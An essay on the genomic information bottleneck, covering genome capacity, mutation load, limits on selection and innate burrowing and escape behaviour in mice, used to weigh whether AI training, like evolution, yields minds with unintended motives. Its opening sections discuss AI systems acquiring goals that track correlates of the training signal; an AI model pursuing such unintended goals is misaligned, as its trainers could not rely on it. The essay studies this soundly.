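# The genomic information bottleneck and the origin of motives in learning

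## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Most people want food, sex and social status. Few want to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, although natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring the ancestors who left the most. Anyone with that goal could donate sperm or eggs, but even people who understand the genetics often do not.

One explanation of the gap starts with the *genomic bottleneck*, the fact that a genome can pass on too little information to specify a brain's wiring connection by connection. Some researchers infer that evolution cannot write goals into a brain. They think it builds reward circuits and learning biases instead, and that goals form during a lifetime. This inference matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Human evolution is a standard example of a process that selected for one thing and produced minds that want another, and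 people disagree about whether the example applies to the training of AI systems.

### The terms

A genome is all the DNA an organism inherits, a long string of four chemical letters called nucleotides. Neurons, the signalling cells of the brain, influence one another through junctions called synapses, which can be strong or weak. A list of a brain's wiring states which two neurons each synapse joins and how strongly.

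A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of *n* equally likely ones takes log₂ *n* bits. Picking one neuron out of eight therefore takes three bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. A nucleotide is one of four letters, so it can hold at most two bits.

Natural selection occurs when inherited differences affect how many offspring individuals leave, so that some variants become more common. An organism's fitness is its expected genetic contribution to later generations, including what it contributes by helping relatives, who share many of its genes. Selection can raise fitness even if no genome represents it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* repeats an observation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that human genomes contain no representation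 of fitness and that people took thousands of years to develop the concept.

The argument depends on distinguishing reward from motive, which ordinary speech conflates. A reward is a signal inside the learner that changes what it does later. A motive, or goal, is a state of affairs, represented in the brain, that guides what the animal plans and does. Suppose a child tries ice cream for the first time. The sugar and fat set off a reward signal, which strengthens whatever led up to the eating. A week later the child sees an ice cream van and works out how to reach it before it drives off. The child's goal is the ice cream, not the signal, which the child need not know exists. But the child seeks out ice cream because of the earlier signal. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* uses the same food to point out that if eating ice cream stopped producing reward, eating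 it would no longer make a person more inclined to seek it out.

The taste for sweetness is innate, meaning it develops reliably without the specific experience that learning it would require. Sweetness is a proxy for calories, a detectable cue that usually accompanies what matters. The proxy fails when somebody sweetens a drink with saccharin. A learning bias is a built-in tendency to learn some things sooner or more easily than others.

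### The premises and the conclusions

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A genome is too small to list a brain's wiring.
2. It therefore specifies rules by which the brain grows and learns.
3. The motive-related parts that it can specify are reward circuits and learning biases.
4. Motives form from these within a lifetime.
5. Motives that form in this way track rewarded experience and not fitness.

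The claims about wiring come from neuroscience. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) introduced the phrase "genomic bottleneck" and estimated that the human genome is about a million times too small to list all the brain's connections. Rules take up far less space than such a list. For example, the single rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours would wire any number of neurons into a grid, though Zador notes that this would not make a very interesting brain. He describes evolution as an outer loop that shapes the learner across generations, and learning as an inner loop that runs within one lifetime.

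Zador was writing about wiring and abilities, however, and the limit on the genome's size is not enough to extend his argument to motives. The sentence "leave as many copies of your genes as you can" has 45 characters, or 360 bits in ordinary computer text, and should fit easily in the human genome, which has room for billions of bits. But a sentence does nothing in a brain that has no circuits for understanding it, and a newborn has no concept of a gene. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* adds the missing step. It argues that genes can wire a circuit to the senses, which are in predictable places, but cannot locate a concept that each brain learns for itself.

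Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* presents the researcher Steven Byrnes's answer to the question of what genes can supply. He divides the brain into two interacting systems. A learning subsystem changes with experience, rather like an artificial neural network that starts from random settings. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem sends it reward signals, which determine what it learns to do. Once an animal is born, selection can no longer adjust that animal's rewards. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* notes that nobody supervises the learner, relabels a reward that went to the wrong behaviour, or supplies new experiences when the animal begins to go astray. Selection can only make a slight change to the reward circuits of the next generation.

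If this is right, we should expect the gap between wants and fitness. Reward circuits respond to things the senses can detect, and learning builds wants around the experiences that activate those circuits. Those experiences tended to correlate with fitness where human ancestors lived. They may not in a town with an ice cream shop, but a person who grows up there still wants ice cream.

People who accept the premises draw one conclusion about human beings and another about machines. The first is that the bottleneck, rather than selection as such, explains why people do not want fitness. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* takes the opposing view, that any process which grows a mind by selecting on results will leave a similar gap. It predicts that grown minds will care about "a bunch of correlates of the training signal". Its example is again food. Humans acquired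 an elaborate set of tastes, in which ice cream is good frozen and bad melted, rather than a preference for whatever they believed would serve their genetic fitness.

We can't easily decide between these explanations using human history, because every brain that selection has produced grew from a genome. The explanations predict different results in a case not found in biology, where a process selects for some outcome and shapes the mind without going through a small genome. If the bottleneck causes the gap, minds made this way should come much closer to wanting the outcome, whereas if selection causes it, they should still want things that correlate with the outcome.

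The conclusion about machines is that AI training is a case of this kind. An artificial neural network has a large set of numbers, called weights, that function like synaptic strengths. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the network's error on some examples, then moves every weight a little in that direction. It changes the weights directly, with no genome in between. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* notes that a breeder, by contrast, has to wait for a useful mutation to appear. Zador makes a similar point about evolution, which acts on wiring only through the genome, whereas learning can act on synapses directly. This is why AI training is compared with the inner loop. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the researcher Quintin Pope, describes Pope's approach, shard theory, as one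 that looks for what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

Part of the argument would hold even without the bottleneck, because the claim that motives track rewarded experience does not depend on genomes. A network that learns from rewards might form its motives this way and end up with ones its trainers did not intend. The trainers would still have an advantage over evolution, because they choose both the experiences and the rewards.

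### What "bottleneck" means

The phrase "genomic bottleneck" has caused much confusion. Biologists already use the similar phrase "genetic bottleneck" for the loss of genetic variety when a population shrinks, which is a different subject. People have also used "genomic bottleneck" itself to mean different things.

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long written conversation, partly about whether an AI system could be highly intelligent without pursuing goals in the world. Ngo observed that humans, unlike neural networks, face a genomic bottleneck, meaning that each person must learn afresh what their parents already knew about the world. With a looser bottleneck, he added, individual humans would have been much worse at tasks they had never met before. Yudkowsky agreed, and when Ngo restated this as the bottleneck having made humans "more agentic", Yudkowsky called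 it indisputable.

Ngo was talking about knowledge and ability, and a difficulty in inheriting knowledge does not by itself explain why people want what they want. He also emphasises how little passes through the genome, whereas Zador emphasises how much does, since he holds that most animal behaviour is innate and that parents pass on the wiring rules behind it in compressed form. They can both be right, because Zador regards humans as an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other animal. But a reader who moves between the two uses of the term can easily mistake evidence for a compressed wiring plan for evidence that parents cannot hand down their knowledge.

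One reader of the conversation objected in the comments that most of the human genome is junk, DNA with no useful function, so evolution had room to pass on more information if that had been advantageous. Another replied that DNA burdens an organism in two ways. Cells spend energy copying it, and the abundance of junk suggests that this burden is small. But useful DNA also needs upkeep, because mutations damage it and selection has to remove the damage. Junk needs no upkeep, so its abundance doesn't indicate how hard useful DNA is to maintain.

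The objector answered that upkeep is a fixed price. Each gene has to bring enough advantage to outweigh its own mutations, and the price is the same whether the animal has a hundred such genes or a hundred thousand. A further commenter, who admitted to never having studied evolutionary genetics, thought that the genes must share a budget instead. Suppose that parents have *n* children each, counting a child as half to either parent, and that one of the *n* makes it to the next generation. Picking one out of *n* supplies log₂ *n* bits. Now let the genome have *L* positions, each carrying *b* bits of useful information on average, and let *u* be the chance of a mutation at each position per generation. Mutation then damages about *Lbu* bits per generation, and the genome loses function whenever

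*Lbu* > log₂ *n*.

With four children and one mutation per hundred million positions (both invented round numbers), selection supplies two bits and can protect at most 200 million positions. This estimate is crude, but it makes the disagreement definite. If each gene takes a fixed amount of selection to maintain, regardless of how many others there are, the hundred-thousandth is as easy to keep as the hundredth. But if all genes draw on the same limited supply, each added gene brings the genome closer to the maximum size that selection can maintain.

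Other commenters thought that the amount of storage was irrelevant. One said that the genome programs the mind only indirectly, through development, and so can install a greater interest in people but not a method for adding numbers. Another replied that animals inherit plenty of specific behaviours, and that the bottleneck was the inability of living things to write their experience into the genes of their young, not the genome's small size or indirect action. Somebody mentioned a bee species that resists a pathogen thanks to a cleaning behaviour that depends on a single gene. A defender of the indirect view guessed that captive beavers gnaw wood to no purpose, which would suggest that they inherit a liking for chewing and not a plan for a dam. The same commenter proposed flint-knapping, the making of stone tools by striking flakes off a rock, as a test. If a few mutations could hardwire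 its motions, then the genome can program a mind directly.

Ngo accepted nearly all of this. Information is hard to get from the parents' brains into the genome and hard to get from the genome into the children's brains, and a large genome is a burden to maintain, although he doubted that this burden was the main reason so little is passed on. He called the combination of these difficulties the bottleneck. He said he would be wrong if animals pass on so little because passing on more would not be very useful. Fawns walk soon after birth and human babies do not, so evolution can evidently build in walking when it is useful enough. Ngo thought usefulness might well explain that difference, but he was more interested in rapid changes, and deer presumably had a very long time to evolve the skill.

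Uselessness is a rival explanation and not a kind of bottleneck. The remaining difficulties are easier to test as four separate limits:

- The *storage limit* is a bound on how many bits of functional information a genome can hold and protect from mutation.
- The *rate limit* is a bound on how many bits selection can add to a genome in each generation. On the shared-budget view it has the same source as the storage limit, since bits that go to repairing old information are not available for adding new information.
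- The *access limit* is the genome's difficulty in referring to a concept that a brain will learn only later, in a place and form not fixed in advance.
- *One-way inheritance* is the fact that what an animal learns is not written back into the genes it passes on. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, puts it bluntly: death wipes out what each generation has learned. (The "sharp left turn" is a conjectured leap in an AI system's abilities that its good behaviour fails to survive.) Humans teach their children, of course, but the lessons have to go in through the child's senses.

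Removing one of these limits does not necessarily remove the others. If a mammal's genome had room for every synapse and never suffered a harmful mutation, it could in principle describe a finished adult brain, including its learned concepts, and attach a reward to any of them. But selection would first have to put this information there. At two bits per generation, accumulating a million billion bits would take 500 trillion generations, more than would have passed since life began even at one generation an hour.

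If the genome stayed as it is but offspring received a copy of their parents' wiring by some other route, they would start life knowing what their parents knew, and the location of each concept in that wiring would be settled before birth. Engineers do something close to this in transfer learning. As Zador points out, they typically start training on a new task with all or much of the connection matrix from a network trained on an earlier one.

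## How much information a genome can hold, gain and keep

### Room for a wiring list

Zador's estimate that the human genome is about a million times too small is simple arithmetic. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, and at two bits each they can hold no more than 6 × 10⁹ bits. That is less than a gigabyte, or roughly an hour of streaming video. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least a thousand synapses, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. To list them, we could go through the neurons one by one and write down the targets of each. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The whole list therefore takes

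10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 620,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly above what his rounded figures give.

The estimate leaves out the strength of each connection, which would take a few more bits to record. It also includes the order in which each neuron's targets are listed, which makes no difference to the wiring. A thousand targets can be ordered in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 ways, so ignoring the order saves about 8.5 bits per synapse. This shortens the list to 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is still 470,000 times too long to fit in the genome.

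The same calculation gives the opposite result for *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes about 8.2 bits, so listing the target of every synapse takes only about 58,000 bits. The worm's genome has about 100 million nucleotides, enough for some 3,500 such lists. Zador reports that the wiring is largely the same from worm to worm in an inbred strain. This doesn't prove that the genome contains a list of connections, because we would also expect similar wiring if every worm followed the same growth rules with little random variation.

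A genome can hold a full list of a worm's neural connections, but not a human's. If each neuron has a thousand synapses, a genome as large as the human genome could list the wiring of about 330,000 neurons.

### How much of the genome counts

These figures assume that every nucleotide is available to describe wiring, but most human DNA has no known function. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimated how much is functional by studying insertions and deletions, mutations that add or remove a stretch of DNA. In DNA that does nothing, these mutations build up at random places, so the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable pattern when we compare two species. Genomes have more long stretches without insertions or deletions than this pattern predicts. Presumably the missing mutations did occur there, but selection removed them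 because they harmed the animals that carried them.

The amount of such constrained DNA depends on the species compared. Rands and colleagues found about 111 million nucleotides for human and horse, but only 69 million for human and mouse, which have diverged further. They attribute this difference to turnover, in which stretches of DNA gain and lose functions over time, so more diverged species share fewer functional stretches. By extrapolating to zero divergence, they estimated that selection currently constrains 8.2% of the human genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%.

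Newer estimates are slightly higher. Christmas and colleagues, in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (2023), aligned the genomes of 240 species and found that at least 332 million human nucleotides, about 10.7%, are unusually well conserved. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports the same amount as 11.6% because he divides by a smaller total. Ponting, who also worked on the 2014 estimate, cautions that the newer methods did not account for known differences in mutation rate along the genome. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* infers that harmful mutations are possible at 9.0% to 9.2% of the nucleotides that do not code for proteins. The ENCODE project reached a much larger figure, 80%, by counting DNA as functional if it showed activity in any of several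 biochemical tests. But a protein can bind to DNA without benefiting the organism, and Ponting notes that 88% of the binding sites examined in the 240-species project were not conserved.

Another objection is that genomes vary widely in length. Zador himself points out that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. The human genome could evidently have been much longer, so its present length can't be a hard constraint. The table shows how far each amount of DNA, at two bits per nucleotide, falls short of the information needed to list the human brain's wiring.

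| DNA counted | Capacity in bits | Times too small |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome | 6.0 × 10⁹ | 620,000 |
| Human DNA conserved across 240 species | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 5.6 million |
| Human DNA constrained according to Rands and colleagues | 5.1 × 10⁸ | 7.3 million |
| A genome 40 times as long as the human one | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 15,000 |

Even a lungfish's genome is far too small. The rows for conserved DNA are less exact than they look, for two reasons that Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) explain in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. Functional DNA probably holds less than two bits per nucleotide, because different sequences can do the same job. But DNA that shows no detectable selection may hold a lot of information in total, if selection affects each nucleotide very slightly.

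The lungfish also doesn't show that a species can have unlimited *functional* DNA. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) notes that genome length bears little relation to an organism's apparent complexity, and that between half and two thirds of the human genome is the inactive remains of DNA that once copied itself around the genome. These remains don't need the upkeep that functional DNA does.

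### Mutation load

A child is born with about 77 new mutations, if we take Galeota-Sprung and colleagues' figures of 6.4 billion nucleotides in both copies of the genome and 1.2 mutations per hundred million nucleotides. About six of these fall in the 8.2% of the genome that Rands and colleagues found to be constrained by selection. If 40% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, each child adds two or three harmful mutations to those it inherited.

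*Mutation load* is the amount by which these mutations lower a population's average fitness, as a proportion of the fitness of someone without any. In the traditional model, each mutation independently multiplies fitness by some factor below one. With *U* new harmful mutations per person in each generation, average fitness settles at *e*⁻ᵁ. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* uses an estimate of 2.2 harmful mutations, which gives an average fitness of *e*⁻²·², or about 0.11, and a load of 0.89. If the harm takes the form of early death, 89% of offspring die without reproducing, so each adult needs about nine offspring to replace itself, or 18 per woman.

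The formula doesn't depend on how harmful the mutations are because milder mutations last longer. A mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by a tenth survives for about ten generations on average, and one that reduces them by a thousandth survives for about a thousand. In either case, the total loss is about one individual's worth of reproduction.

Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, used this model to calculate how much functional DNA people could afford. If *n* nucleotides are functional and each has a chance *u* of a harmful mutation per generation, the number of offspring each person needs is

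1 / (1 − 2*u*)ⁿ.

Graur assumed that human populations could have sustained at most two offspring per person, or four per couple. His lowest estimate of *u* was 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If 15% of the genome is functional, *n* is about 920 million and each person needs 2.1 offspring, so he concluded that the functional share can't exceed 15%. If 80% were functional, as ENCODE had claimed, each couple would need 102 children, all but two of whom would die or fail to reproduce.

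This limit agrees well with the measured 8% to 12%, but only because Graur assumed that just 4% of mutations in functional DNA do harm. His own best estimate from experiments is about 40%, and at that rate the formula allows less than 2% of the genome to be functional. He recognised that this was "clearly false" and inferred that harmful mutations must be rarer than the experiments suggest. The formula could equally be overestimating the harm they do. *The Case for Junk DNA* shows that such limits also depend heavily on how many harmful mutations people can tolerate. If they could tolerate only one each per generation, about 1% of the human genome could be functional, but newer estimates of their tolerance raise this to 10%.

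Galeota-Sprung and colleagues argue that the traditional model is wrong to compare the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations, because no such person has ever existed. Suppose that 5% of the genome is functional and that a single copy of a harmful mutation reduces fitness by 0.5%. The average person then carries about 320 such mutations, and the chance of carrying none is about *e*⁻³²⁰. The number varies modestly by chance, so in a population of a billion, the person with the fewest would still carry about 230.

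That person would be about 1.56 times as fit as the average, whereas the imaginary perfect person would be nearly five times as fit. In general, if *n* is now the number of functional sites in one copy of the genome and *s* is the fraction of fitness lost by someone with two copies of a mutation, the fittest person likely to exist is about

*e* raised to the power 5√(*nus*)

times as fit as the average. Even if the whole genome were functional, this would be only 7.4 when *s* is 1%, and 1.9 when *s* is 0.1%. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues do not believe that the whole genome is functional. Their conclusion is that mutation load is not what keeps the functional part small.

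Their calculation assumes that people compete with one another. In a stable population, the average person replaces themselves, however many mutations everyone carries. Like Graur, they assume that mutations affect fitness independently, which keeps the mathematics manageable but may not be accurate.

The formula also helps with the earlier disagreement over whether each gene requires a fixed amount of selection to maintain or draws on a supply shared with other genes. All the functional sites appear in one expression, so they share a limit. But they appear under a square root, so functional DNA becomes harder to maintain only slowly as it accumulates. Raising the functional part from 5% to 20% of the genome quadruples the number of sites but increases the fittest person's advantage only from 1.56 to about 2.4.

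A population can also maintain its fitness without removing every harmful mutation, because beneficial mutations can compensate for those that remain. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* simulated a population of 20,000 with two new harmful mutations per individual per generation. Fairly rare and mild beneficial mutations were enough to compensate, although the harmful ones slowed adaptation somewhat.

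### How selection adds information

Before selection can maintain information it has to put it there. If selection had no effect on some position in the genome, any of the four letters would be about equally likely to end up there. If selection makes one particular letter certain, it has added two bits. Usually it only changes the odds. Hledík and colleagues measure the information by comparing the probability of each outcome with selection, ψ, to its probability without selection, φ:

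*D* = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ).

Consider a site with two possible variants that would be equally common without selection. If selection makes the better one 67% likely, the formula gives about 0.09 bits. That is very little, but a trait such as height depends on a great many sites. In one simulation, a thousand sites with similarly slight biases held 88 bits in total.

Selection adds information because some individuals leave more offspring than others. Call an individual's number of offspring divided by the average its relative fitness, *w*, and let *x* be the proportion of the population with each value. Hledík and colleagues define the cost of selection in a generation as

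*C* = Σ *xw* log₂ *w*.

If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, the cost of selection is one bit. If half has a relative fitness of 1.2 and the other half 0.8, the cost is about 0.03 bits. A species whose members have few young cannot sustain a high cost, because no individual can leave many more offspring than the average.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura in 1961, and Robert Worden in *A speed limit for evolution* (1995), concluded that a genome gains no more information per generation than this cost. At 0.03 bits per generation, a genome would take 33 generations to gain one bit. The estimate of log₂ *n* bits from *n* children, which came up in the debate over the bottleneck, uses similar accounting. But Kimura and Worden both treated evolution as deterministic, with variants spreading through selection alone. In real populations, chance also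 has a large influence, and selection can alter the odds at many sites at once.

The physicist David MacKay showed in 2003 that a population can gain genetic information much faster if it reproduces sexually. In his model, a genome is a string of sites, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number that are right. The fitter half of the offspring survive. An offspring with one parent is a copy of that parent apart from new mutations, so the population can improve by only about one site per generation. With two parents, it can improve by a number of sites on the order of the square root of the genome's length.

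Suppose that a genome has 10,000 sites and that two unrelated parents each have the correct version at a random half of them. The parents differ at about 5,000 sites, and a child gets the correct version of each with probability one half. The number of correct sites therefore varies among the children with a standard deviation of about 35. Keeping the better half of the children raises the average by about 28 sites in one generation. This assumes that the sites contribute to fitness independently and that reproduction shuffles them freely. Neither is quite true of real genomes, in which neighbouring sites tend to be inherited together.

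Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound. In a population of *N* individuals, the information gained per generation is at most

*kNC*,

where *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. The factor of *N* arises because there are *N* offspring and each has its own parents. Selection can slightly bias every one of these draws, and the biases add up to a change in how common each variant is. The bound holds with or without the shuffling of genes and does not assume that sites act independently. It does require a definite model of reproduction, and the authors proved it for several standard ones.

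Populations come close to the bound only when selection on each site is weak. If one individual in a population of 100 carries a new variant, the variant has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everybody without selection. Letting only that individual reproduce would make the spread certain. This would add log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits of information but take 6.6 bits of selection, which is no better than Kimura's limit. Milder selection raises the variant's chance of spreading to everybody by less, but can add up to *N* bits of information for each bit of selection. Strong selection is wasteful because much of its effect is to make the variant spread faster, and only the final outcome counts as information in the genome.

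For human ancestors, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits. The effective population is the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one, and is usually much smaller than a head count. The bound is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. At that rate, information equal to a tenth of the genome's capacity could accumulate in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changes in conditions may have reversed earlier gains. But 600 bits is 20,000 times the older limit, so arguments that evolution is slow because selection can add only a bit or two per generation are much weaker than they appear.

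### How selection keeps information

Mutation gradually randomizes every site, so a genome needs selection even to keep the information it has. Early estimates by J. B. S. Haldane and Manfred Eigen implied that selection can maintain about 1/μ functional sites, where μ is the mutation rate per site. For humans this is about 80 million sites, or 200 million if we count only harmful mutations. Rands and colleagues found about 250 million constrained nucleotides, so humans are already at or beyond this limit.

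Hledík and colleagues found no general bound on maintenance to match their bound on accumulation. They did calculate the two extremes for a single site with two variants. When selection is strong, it removes each harmful mutation soon after it appears, and the information maintained for each bit of cost is about

ln 2 / μ.

When selection is weak, both variants persist, with the better one somewhat more common. Selection then maintains up to

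*N* / [μ(1 + 4*N*μ)]

bits for the same cost. With the human mutation rate, a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits, strong selection would maintain fewer than two million bits. Weak selection would maintain 25 billion, several times the capacity of the whole genome. The real figure must lie between these, depending on how selection is distributed over the genome.

Extending the result from one site to many assumes that the sites do not interfere. Simulations with 10,000 sites supported this assumption when selection was weak and genes shuffled freely. Without shuffling, the population maintained less information for the same amount of selection. Hledík and colleagues cite an earlier result by Chris Watkins that an asexual population can maintain only about ln(*N*)/μ bits, regardless of the amount of selection. They suggest that in a sexual species like ours, genome length or some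 other factor probably limits information more than the amount of selection does.

### Learning that the genes do not pass on

All of this information enters the genome through births and deaths. Animals also gain information by learning, but their genes do not pass it on. Pope compares the speeds of the two processes by supposing that a brain makes only two changes per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain would then make about 1.2 billion changes in the time evolution takes to make one. Culture preserves a little of what people learn. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives them, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

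The calculation treats one change to a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks this underrates brains, because he expects a change in a brain to be more efficient than a generation of selection. But selection acts on a whole population and could add as many as 600 bits per generation under Hledík and colleagues' bound, while many changes in a brain soon fade or repeat earlier learning. Nobody knows how many lasting bits an average change adds. At one bit per change, a brain would gain about two million times as much information in a generation as the genome could, and even at a thousandth of a bit, it would gain about 2,000 times as much.

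Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputed the claim that an animal's learning dies with it. Besides genes, animals influence their young through chemical marks on DNA, hormones, conditions in the womb, microbes passed from parent to offspring, and teaching, and beavers also leave dams. Kulveit argued that because passing on information is so useful, evolution has repeatedly found ways to do it, and it would be surprising if a huge gain had remained for human culture to discover. He pointed to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it, and which make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey's cortex. He thought they could pass a great deal of information to the young by letting them copy their parents.

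Pope replied that these channels are full. Each generation of beavers gets roughly the same head start from its parents, so the species does not accumulate knowledge, whereas human culture can grow from one generation to the next. Kulveit doubted that mirror neurons were anywhere near capacity. He argued that if monkeys pass on little through a channel that could carry more, the likelier reason is that passing on more would not benefit them enough. He suspected that people crossed some threshold, perhaps by acquiring symbolic language, that let them use existing channels far better. He compared this to plugging a modem into an old telephone line.

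The disagreement is mostly about why human abilities grew so quickly, and neither side has measured how much information any of these channels carries. It matters less for the inheritance of motives, because none of the channels Kulveit lists copies a parent's learned connections into its offspring. Hormones and chemical marks can adjust how a brain develops, while teaching and imitation still require the young animal to do its own learning. Kulveit is right that learning does not simply vanish at death, and a young animal may well come to want something because its parents did.

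### Which limits bind

Under any estimate of functional DNA, the human genome is too small to store a complete wiring list for the brain. Even at 600 bits per generation, the list would also take about six trillion generations to accumulate. The genome can therefore specify the wiring only through compressed rules for growing it. Neither the storage limit nor the rate limit rules out a complete wiring list for *C. elegans*.

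Mutation load adds no tight limit of its own on how much information a genome can hold. It implies a low limit only if we compare people with an ideal genotype that never exists, or if most selection is strong.

One-way inheritance applies to any animal that learns, however large its genome, though selection may slowly build the same knowledge into the genes.

Despite these limits, a genome has room for a short description of a goal. Even if the circuits to recognise the goal and act on it took a million bits, they would use about 0.2% of the capacity of the constrained DNA. If evolution could not write such a goal into the brain, the reason would have to be the access limit, or that the goal was never useful enough for selection to favour it.

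## How a small genome can encode detailed behaviour

Zador concluded that most animal behaviour is innate, even though the genome is too small to list a brain's wiring, and that animals are not the blank slates some AI researchers imagine.

Zador starts with young animals. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Artificial networks often need far more experience. Zador mentions one that learned to answer questions about images from more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would take about four months to ask that many. He infers that animals which function so soon after birth must be born with much of the necessary wiring. He then argues that because the genome is too small to list that wiring, it must store it in compressed form.

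Other people assume that useful wiring can't be compressed very far, so they infer from the same small genome that animals must learn nearly everything.

### Short rules and large structures

The space a structure needs in a genome depends on its regularity as well as its size. A list of the first billion even numbers would fill several gigabytes, but the rule that generates it fits on one line, whereas a list of a billion random numbers has no such rule.

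Most possible wiring plans are like the random list. A genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits has at most 2 to the power 6 × 10⁹ possible versions. If development always turned the same genome into the same brain, it could produce no more than that many brains. A human brain has about 2 to the power 2.8 × 10¹⁵ possible wiring plans, so genomes could produce only a tiny fraction of them. Describing a plan picked at random would almost certainly take nearly as much space as listing it in full.

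Many different wirings of a network can do the same job about equally well, and evolution needs only one that a short set of rules can generate. The genome's storage limit therefore rules out only wiring that cannot be compressed into such rules. Whether the wiring for a particular behaviour can be compressed this way is a question for experiments.

Biologists know of many wiring rules that save space in the genome. For example, neurons carry marker proteins on their surfaces that growing fibres use to find their targets. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, seems to repeat similar modules many times. But Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that a repeated module can't by itself hold specialised knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of foxes.

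Zador gives an example of a short rule with a much more specialised result. Given the rules of the board game Go, the sentence "find the network that plays Go as well as possible" specifies a very complicated network, but finding that network takes a huge search. If a genome relied on rules like this, the animal would have to do the search by learning, so such rules do not help to explain what a colt can do on its first day. Explaining that requires rules that produce working circuits without much practice.

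### Burrows, shadows and silent brains

Some of the best evidence that genomes contain such rules comes from the burrows of mice in the genus *Peromyscus*. The deer mouse, *P. maniculatus*, digs a short tunnel to a nest. The oldfield mouse, *P. polionotus*, digs a long tunnel to its nest and then a second one that rises from the nest and stops just below the surface. In an emergency, the mouse can break through the remaining soil and escape.

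Weber and Hoekstra (2009), in *The evolution of burrowing behaviour in deer mice (genus Peromyscus)*, tested 73 mice of seven species from laboratory stocks. The oldfield mice came from a stock bred in captivity for 54 years. Each mouse spent 48 hours alone in a large box of sandy soil, and the researchers then filled whatever it had dug with foam to make a cast. They repeated this three times per mouse. The longest burrows of the oldfield mice averaged 42 cm, and all but two of these mice built escape tunnels, which no other species did. Deer mice that dug a proper burrow made one only about 12 to 14 cm long.

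These mice could hardly have learned the design from wild relatives, but their parents might still have influenced them. Metz, Bedford and colleagues tested this by swapping pups between the two species (*Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, 2017). Of the 16 oldfield pups raised by deer mice, 8 built escape tunnels, compared with 22 of the 53 raised by their own species. Deer mouse pups raised by oldfield mice never built one, and they started burrowing no earlier than other deer mice, at about 27 days old. Oldfield mice can start at 17 days. They are smaller than deer mice and ran less far on a wheel, so greater strength at that age does not explain their earlier start.

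Fostering can't rule out influences in the womb, as Metz and colleagues acknowledge, but their breeding experiments also point to a genetic influence. Hybrids of the two species burrowed like oldfield mice. When the researchers crossed these hybrids with deer mice, the offspring inherited different mixtures of the two genomes. Offspring with an oldfield copy of one genetic marker dug 28 cm on average as adults, compared with 22 cm for those without it. Those with the oldfield copy were also more likely to start digging young.

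Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023, *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*) bred deer mice that carried a single stretch of oldfield mouse DNA, less than 0.5% of the genome. They compared these mice with siblings that lacked it, so both groups had the same mothers and home cages. One copy lengthened burrows from 11.0 to 13.6 cm. The oldfield DNA also made the mice kick loose sand backwards with both hind legs more often, which appears to be why their burrows were longer. Oldfield mice often kick this way, but deer mice seldom do. The DNA had no detectable effect on how soon the mice began to dig or how long they spent digging.

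Evolution therefore seems able to adjust small parts of a behaviour. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra had already found, in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, that different genetic changes affect different parts of the burrow. But oldfield mice also start digging sooner than the other species and spend more time at it, which Harringmeyer and colleagues interpret as a stronger innate drive. Metz and colleagues had suggested that changes in drive might explain both the earlier start and the longer tunnels.

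Mice also respond to a predator they have never met. In the "looming test", which *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* credits to Yilmaz and Meister, a dark disk expands rapidly on a screen to imitate an approaching bird of prey. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* reports that 58 adult laboratory mice that had never seen such a disk either ran and then froze, or froze at once. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled from overhead disks in 42 of 56 trials, typically within half a second. They fled less often, and more slowly, when the disk was on a screen to the side.

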